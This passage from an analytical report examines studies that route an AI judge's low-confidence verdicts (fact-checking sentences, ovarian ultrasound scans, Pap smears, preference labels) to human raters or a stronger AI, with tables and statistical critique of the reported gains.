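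In the table, exactly one judge is right on only nine of the 20 items where the AI is unsure. The person is right on six of these and the AI on three. Nine coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. If the proportions stayed the same, a study would need about 750 items to have an 80% chance of detecting that the person is better on the items where the AI is unsure.

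## Trials that divide judgments between people and models

Testing whether it would help to refer an AI's doubtful items to people requires judgments of those items from both the AI and people. In a study published in October 2025, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected both for 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for its users in late 2023 and early 2024. They asked an AI and several people whether each sentence was accurate.

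### Checking 1,918 sentences

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues trained to check facts. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, and gives a verdict on each claim and then on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted answers, and took the majority verdict of the rest. Its confidence is the share of those runs that agree with the majority, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.

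For the human verdicts, they recruited 475 people online without selecting them for skill at fact-checking. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings. A single rating was right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 80.6%, while the AI was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people did better than the AI. The first row of this table follows from the other two:

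| Sentences | Number | AI right | People's majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| AI confidence 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Sending the 280 sentences to people replaces an accuracy of 60.5% with one of 71.3%. That is 280 × 0.108, or about 30 more correct verdicts, and 30 out of 1,918 is 1.6 percentage points. The combined accuracy is therefore 89.3%, which is the figure that Jain and colleagues report. (Their appendix gives 84.7% instead of 80.6% for the human majority vote, without explaining the difference. The gain depends only on the 280 sentences, so it stays the same if 71.3% is right.)

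The AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences above the threshold, which no person would see. On the type-2 ROC plot, this threshold has an H2 of 0.90 and an F2 of 0.53. Even with perfect human raters, the combined accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5%.

The human work was also considerable. At 5.5 ratings each, the 280 sentences need about 1,540 ratings, or two hours of work for each extra correct verdict at the raters' average pace of 25 ratings an hour. Fewer ratings per sentence would be more efficient. In a later group of raters, a single unaided rating was right on 67.3% of these sentences, which would give a gain of 1.0 point for less than a fifth of the work.

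Raters also gave their own confidence on a four-point scale, but Jain and colleagues did not use it in their analysis. Anyone with the data could draw the raters' type-2 ROC curve to see whether a rater's low confidence is a good reason to ask for a second opinion.

### Testing the 1.6-point gain

Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds with the highest combined accuracy on these same 1,918 sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it. This makes the result look better than it is. One end of the joint risk–coverage curve is the AI working alone, so the best point on the curve is always at least as accurate as the AI, even if routing is useless. The reported p-value of 0.012 does not account for the search for a threshold.

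Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though. Combined accuracy was above the AI's over a range of thresholds below 0.74, and when a later wave of raters judged all the sentences again, the same threshold gave 90.3%. This confirms only the human side of the result, because the sentences and the AI's verdicts were unchanged. The estimate of the gain is also imprecise. If the human and AI errors on the 280 sentences were independent, the 95% interval for the difference of 10.8 points would run from about 3 to 19 points, and the interval for the overall gain from 0.4 to 2.7 points.

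The reference labels are another weakness, because they came from people. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label was used. If they and the online raters made the same mistake about a sentence that the AI judged correctly, it would count as a success for people and a failure for the AI. Correcting that label would therefore change the difference in their numbers of correct judgments by two. Correcting fifteen such labels, or about 5% of the 280, would erase the gain. Jain and colleagues checked some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate, but the sentences on which the AI is unsure are probably also the ones that fact-checkers find hardest.

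### Showing people the evidence

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided a pool of raters into ten groups, one of which worked unaided while the others saw different parts of the AI's output. All ten groups judged sentences from the 611 on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower. These are three of the groups' individual accuracies on the 280 sentences (the 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row):

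| What raters saw | All 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. This was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). However, nine kinds of help were tested. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about 19%.

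A larger group of 264 raters then judged sentences from the same 611, with search results and quotations as evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues compare this with the 89.3% from unaided raters and find the difference significant. But the unaided ratings came from the first wave, and the new group could include people from earlier waves, so the comparison mixes the effects of evidence and practice.

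The third wave suggests that practice mattered a great deal. Unaided raters were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Routing gave 90.3% accuracy with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence, a difference of about four sentences. Showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so following it could reduce accuracy more once raters were practised.

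### Ultrasound scans and Pap smears

Konuk and colleagues had already studied routing in 2024, using 17,119 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries. The reference diagnoses came from laboratory examination of tissue, so they did not depend on anyone's reading of a scan. Sixty-six doctors, half of them experts, had assessed the scans, giving about 14 opinions on each patient. Konuk and colleagues trained seven kinds of network and simulated having each one decide the cases in which it had high confidence and leave the rest to a doctor.

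They scored the results partly by F1, which combines the share of cancer diagnoses that are right with the share of cancers found. Two of the methods had very different best coverages on scans from familiar hospitals:

| Method | F1, network alone | AUROC2 | AURC | Coverage with the best joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.787 | 0.740 | 0.077 | 0.95 |
| Stein variational gradient descent | 0.741 | 0.798 | 0.085 | 0.60 |

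The second method trains a varied set of networks together. It had the highest AUROC2 of the seven but the worst F1 and AURC when used alone. A network that makes more errors but reliably gives them lower confidence than its correct answers should refer more cases, and the coverage at which this method performed best is consistent with this.

Konuk and colleagues conclude that the standard measures are misleading, because temperature scaling scored poorly on them but gave the best results when supporting doctors. Their argument for measuring the joint system is sound, but this ranking is weak evidence for it. The test set had only 278 patients, and the seven methods' areas under the joint F1 curve, for coverages from 0.5 to 1, ranged from 0.388 to 0.394. Their best results also use the coverage that scored highest on the test data, so they have the same upward bias as the DeepMind threshold.

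On scans from unfamiliar machines, the joint systems' F1 was about 4% higher than that of both doctors and networks, and they used 75% less of the doctors' time. The networks outperformed doctors at familiar hospitals but not at unfamiliar ones, where the joint systems needed more referrals.

The doctors' readings did not come from a live referral system, and people may judge a case differently if they know why it reached them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi et al., 2022) studied how telling people about an AI's deferral affects their accuracy. Dvijotham and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2023) studied deferral from diagnostic AI to clinicians.

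Other medical work stops before a specialist reads the referred cases. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared a single network with a pair whose probabilities were averaged, on 917 images of cervical cells. The pair had a lower AURC (0.0022 against 0.0045) but missed more abnormal cells (14 against 10). Those misses need not be a disadvantage if uncertain images are referred, because the pair made no errors on the 72.8% of images it was most confident about. All 14 were among the remaining 250 or so, and if a specialist read those, the number of errors left would depend entirely on her accuracy.

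### Advice instead of routing

The AI can also advise a person who makes every final decision. The person then chooses when to follow the AI, whereas routing uses a fixed rule. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) asked whether a less accurate adviser could be more useful if its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

Their theory assumes an ideal person who knows how often the AI is right at each confidence level and follows it whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. Suppose that her own chance of being right is h on every item. In this report's notation, her final accuracy is then

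aH2 + (1 − c)h

where a, H2 and c describe the AI at the confidence level where she starts to follow it. The first term counts the AI's right answers that she accepts, and the second counts her own right answers on the other items. This equals one minus the joint risk for a person with the same error rate on every item, so ideal use of advice is the same as ideal routing by the AI's confidence.

In Li and Steyvers' model, a person who is right 55% of the time can gain more from an AI that is also right 55% of the time but has an AUROC2 of 0.99 than from one that is right 66% of the time but whose confidence is useless. She should follow the first AI when its confidence is above the threshold where H2 is 0.95 and F2 is 0.05, and otherwise use her own judgment. Coverage is then 0.545, and her accuracy is 0.52 + 0.455 × 0.55, or 77%. With the second AI, she can do no better than follow it every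 time, for an accuracy of 66%.

They tested this with 110 people, who watched moving dots for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. After giving an answer and a confidence rating, each person saw the answer and confidence of one of five AI advisers and could change their mind. They then learned the correct answer, and did this 100 times. The last column applies the formula to a person who is right 55% of the time:

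| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC2 | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal use of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The least accurate adviser helped people more than three of the four more accurate advisers did, and these differences were statistically significant. People can slightly exceed the ideal figure because their own confidence varies from trial to trial, which the formula ignores. The reversal does not hold for someone who is almost never right alone, because that person should always follow the AI, and then only the AI's accuracy matters.

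This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result, where showing people the AI's verdict and confidence did not help. However, the ten groups of DeepMind raters saw only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower, and their accuracies in the table are for sentences at 0.62 or lower. Leaving out the AI's confident verdicts removed much of the information in its confidence. The people watching dots saw the whole range of confidence and got feedback after every trial, so they could learn when to trust it. The experimenters in the dot study also set the AI's accuracy themselves, so its errors need not have fallen on the trials that people found hard.

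When an AI only gives advice, a person still has to judge every item and decide when to trust the AI. Malone, one of the researchers behind a review of human–AI teams, told MIT Sloan that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. If so, advice is riskiest where the AI is stronger than the person. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* instead uses a logistic regression to combine the person's and the AI's answers, weighting each by its confidence. This method improved team performance on images and on forecasts of neuroscience results, but it also needs a human judgment on every item.

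### A wider set of tasks

Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also led a follow-up that used a newer model and chose its thresholds on a separate set of items. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people items from tests of science, fact-finding, long documents and deception detection. They set the thresholds on 40% of the items and measured the results on the other 952.

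GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of those items and the human majority on 49.9%. Routing reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, better than GPT-5-mini alone. On a subset of items where the AI was least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. Sending those items to people would have lowered accuracy, but doing so raised accuracy in the DeepMind study.

The shared difficulty of the items does not fully explain the reversal. In both studies, people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the items where the AI was unsure. But the DeepMind raters started only 7 points behind the AI, while Xu and colleagues' participants started 19 points behind and were still 9 points behind on the items where the AI was least confident.

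On 8.9% of the items, people were right and the AI was wrong, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. Xu and colleagues found that the AI's confidence was distributed similarly for its right and wrong answers, and so did little to identify these items.

They also showed people the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. This raised human accuracy on the doubtful items from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%, a difference of less than one item in a test set of 122. People improved mainly on items where one of the AI's suggestions was right. Most items in this study ask people to answer a question rather than judge an AI's output, and the participants were not specialists. The study is therefore weaker evidence about trained checkers than about the general danger of assuming that people can handle whatever an AI finds hard.

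### Escalating to a stronger AI

Several recent systems send doubtful cases to a stronger AI instead of a person. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) does this for preference labels, which record the better of two answers and help train language models. A small model scores most pairs, and a large language model judges those the small one is uncertain about.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested the idea more thoroughly. JEV is a commercial AI judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation, at less than 1% of the price of GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model. They compared the two on 4,850 items, some of which asked for the better of two answers and some whether an answer agreed with the evidence supplied:

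| Items | Number | JEV right | GPT-6 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV's confidence 0.9 or higher | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| JEV's confidence below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |

The first judge's confidence again helps identify the items on which the second judge is better. Li and colleagues used a confidence threshold fixed in advance to escalate 31% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. This test is cleaner than DeepMind's because the threshold could not have been fitted to chance patterns in the test items.

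A third step could send the remaining doubtful items to people, but many of these items may have no reliable answer. JEV and GPT-6 each scored 9.6% on the 311 items that at least ten of thirteen other AI judges got wrong. A team member rechecked a sample without seeing the labels or the AI verdicts. Of 26 factual items that both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently missed, 24 had labels that the evidence did not support, so people who received these items would mostly have been correcting the labels.

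Preference labels are different because people's opinions define the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) asked an AI judge and human annotators which of two stories was more like a third, with confidence ratings from 1 to 5. When the AI gave a 2 or 3, it agreed with the annotators no more often than chance. When it gave a 5, as it usually did, and the annotators gave a 4 or 5, agreement was about 95% or higher. Sending the AI's low-rated verdicts to people would therefore replace chance-level verdicts with human opinions, although another annotator might disagree with them.

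*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that even trained annotators found some preference pairs hard to decide. It also found that labels from an AI working under human guidance agreed with a trusted set of human labels more often than labels from people alone or the AI alone. This result supports dividing the work but does not isolate the effect of sending uncertain verdicts to people.

### Choosing a threshold for new items

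A threshold tuned on one sample can fail on the next, even if the work doesn't change. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* notes that such a threshold doesn't formally guarantee the error rate among accepted verdicts. It describes two methods, Trust or Escalate and SCOPE, that guarantee a level of agreement with people when an AI compares two answers. But *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) warns that earlier such guarantees assume that agreement rises with confidence, which can be false on new items. It trains a separate confidence estimator to make these failures rarer.

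These guarantees cover only the verdicts that the AI keeps, so a team could meet its error target on those verdicts and still be less accurate overall than the AI alone.

Li and colleagues measured how much it helps to choose the escalation threshold cautiously. Suppose a team has about 100 labelled items and wants to escalate as little as possible without losing more than two points of accuracy compared with using GPT-6 for everything. If it relies on the estimated accuracy at each threshold, it has about a 45% chance of losing more than two points. If it relies on the lower end of a confidence interval instead, the chance is about 5%, or below 1% when each type of task has its own threshold.

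They then ran the cautious rule on 570 pairs from two new, harder types of task, with 100 labels for each type. JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The rule escalated 74% of the pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but cost only a quarter less than GPT-6 alone. It stayed accurate by escalating a larger share of pairs than before, so a team with a fixed number of human checkers could not have followed this rule.

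The mix of items can also change. About three quarters of Albzour and Lam's images show abnormal cells, while most slides in a screening programme are normal. If the network errs more often on one kind of cell than the other, the selective risk at a given threshold will differ between the two settings, even if each kind looks the same in both.

Changes in the human judges may matter less for the threshold. After the DeepMind raters had gained practice, the best threshold for their unaided majority vote rose from 0.62 to 0.70, but using the new threshold would have raised accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.4%. People and the model are about equally accurate on cases near the best threshold, so a small error in placing it has little effect on overall accuracy.

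### How stronger AI judges change the referrals

As AI becomes more accurate, people outperform it by enough to justify their cost on fewer items. Suppose a new model made half as many errors as the DeepMind judge, both on the 280 doubtful sentences and on the others. Its accuracy on the 280 would be about 80%, up from 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the first wave of raters, who were 71.3% accurate, would then lower overall accuracy. Giving them to the practised group with evidence, who were 84.5% accurate, would still raise it by about 0.6 points. Whether people remain useful therefore depends on their training as well as on the AI.

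The improved judge would still make about 62 errors on sentences above the old threshold. Raising the threshold to catch them would send people many sentences that the AI judges better than they do. It would be more useful to find a feature other than confidence that marks the errors, such as topic or type of text.

Li and colleagues found that, on 200 general responses with no reference text to check against, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, yet their average confidence was above 90%. JEV's AUROC2 on these responses was 0.50, so no threshold on its confidence would have picked out its errors. If people can judge such text more reliably, they should judge all of it. JEV also made more confident errors when the worse of two answers had the more elaborate style.

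Two AI judges may also be confidently wrong together. JEV gave its highest possible confidence to 2,332 items and got about 51 of them wrong according to the labels. GPT-6 was right where JEV was right and wrong where JEV was wrong on all but two items, so escalating from one to the other would have corrected almost none of these errors. Some of these apparent errors probably come from faulty labels, but finding out requires people to check a random sample of the verdicts that the AI judges accept.

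Such checks need larger samples as the AI improves. In a random sample of 1,000 verdicts, a judge that is wrong 12% of the time would make about 120 errors, while one that is wrong 1% of the time would make about 10. Jain and colleagues also expect reliable expert labels to become harder to collect as AI judges approach the experts' own level, and without those labels nobody can measure whether people or the AI are more accurate on the doubtful items.
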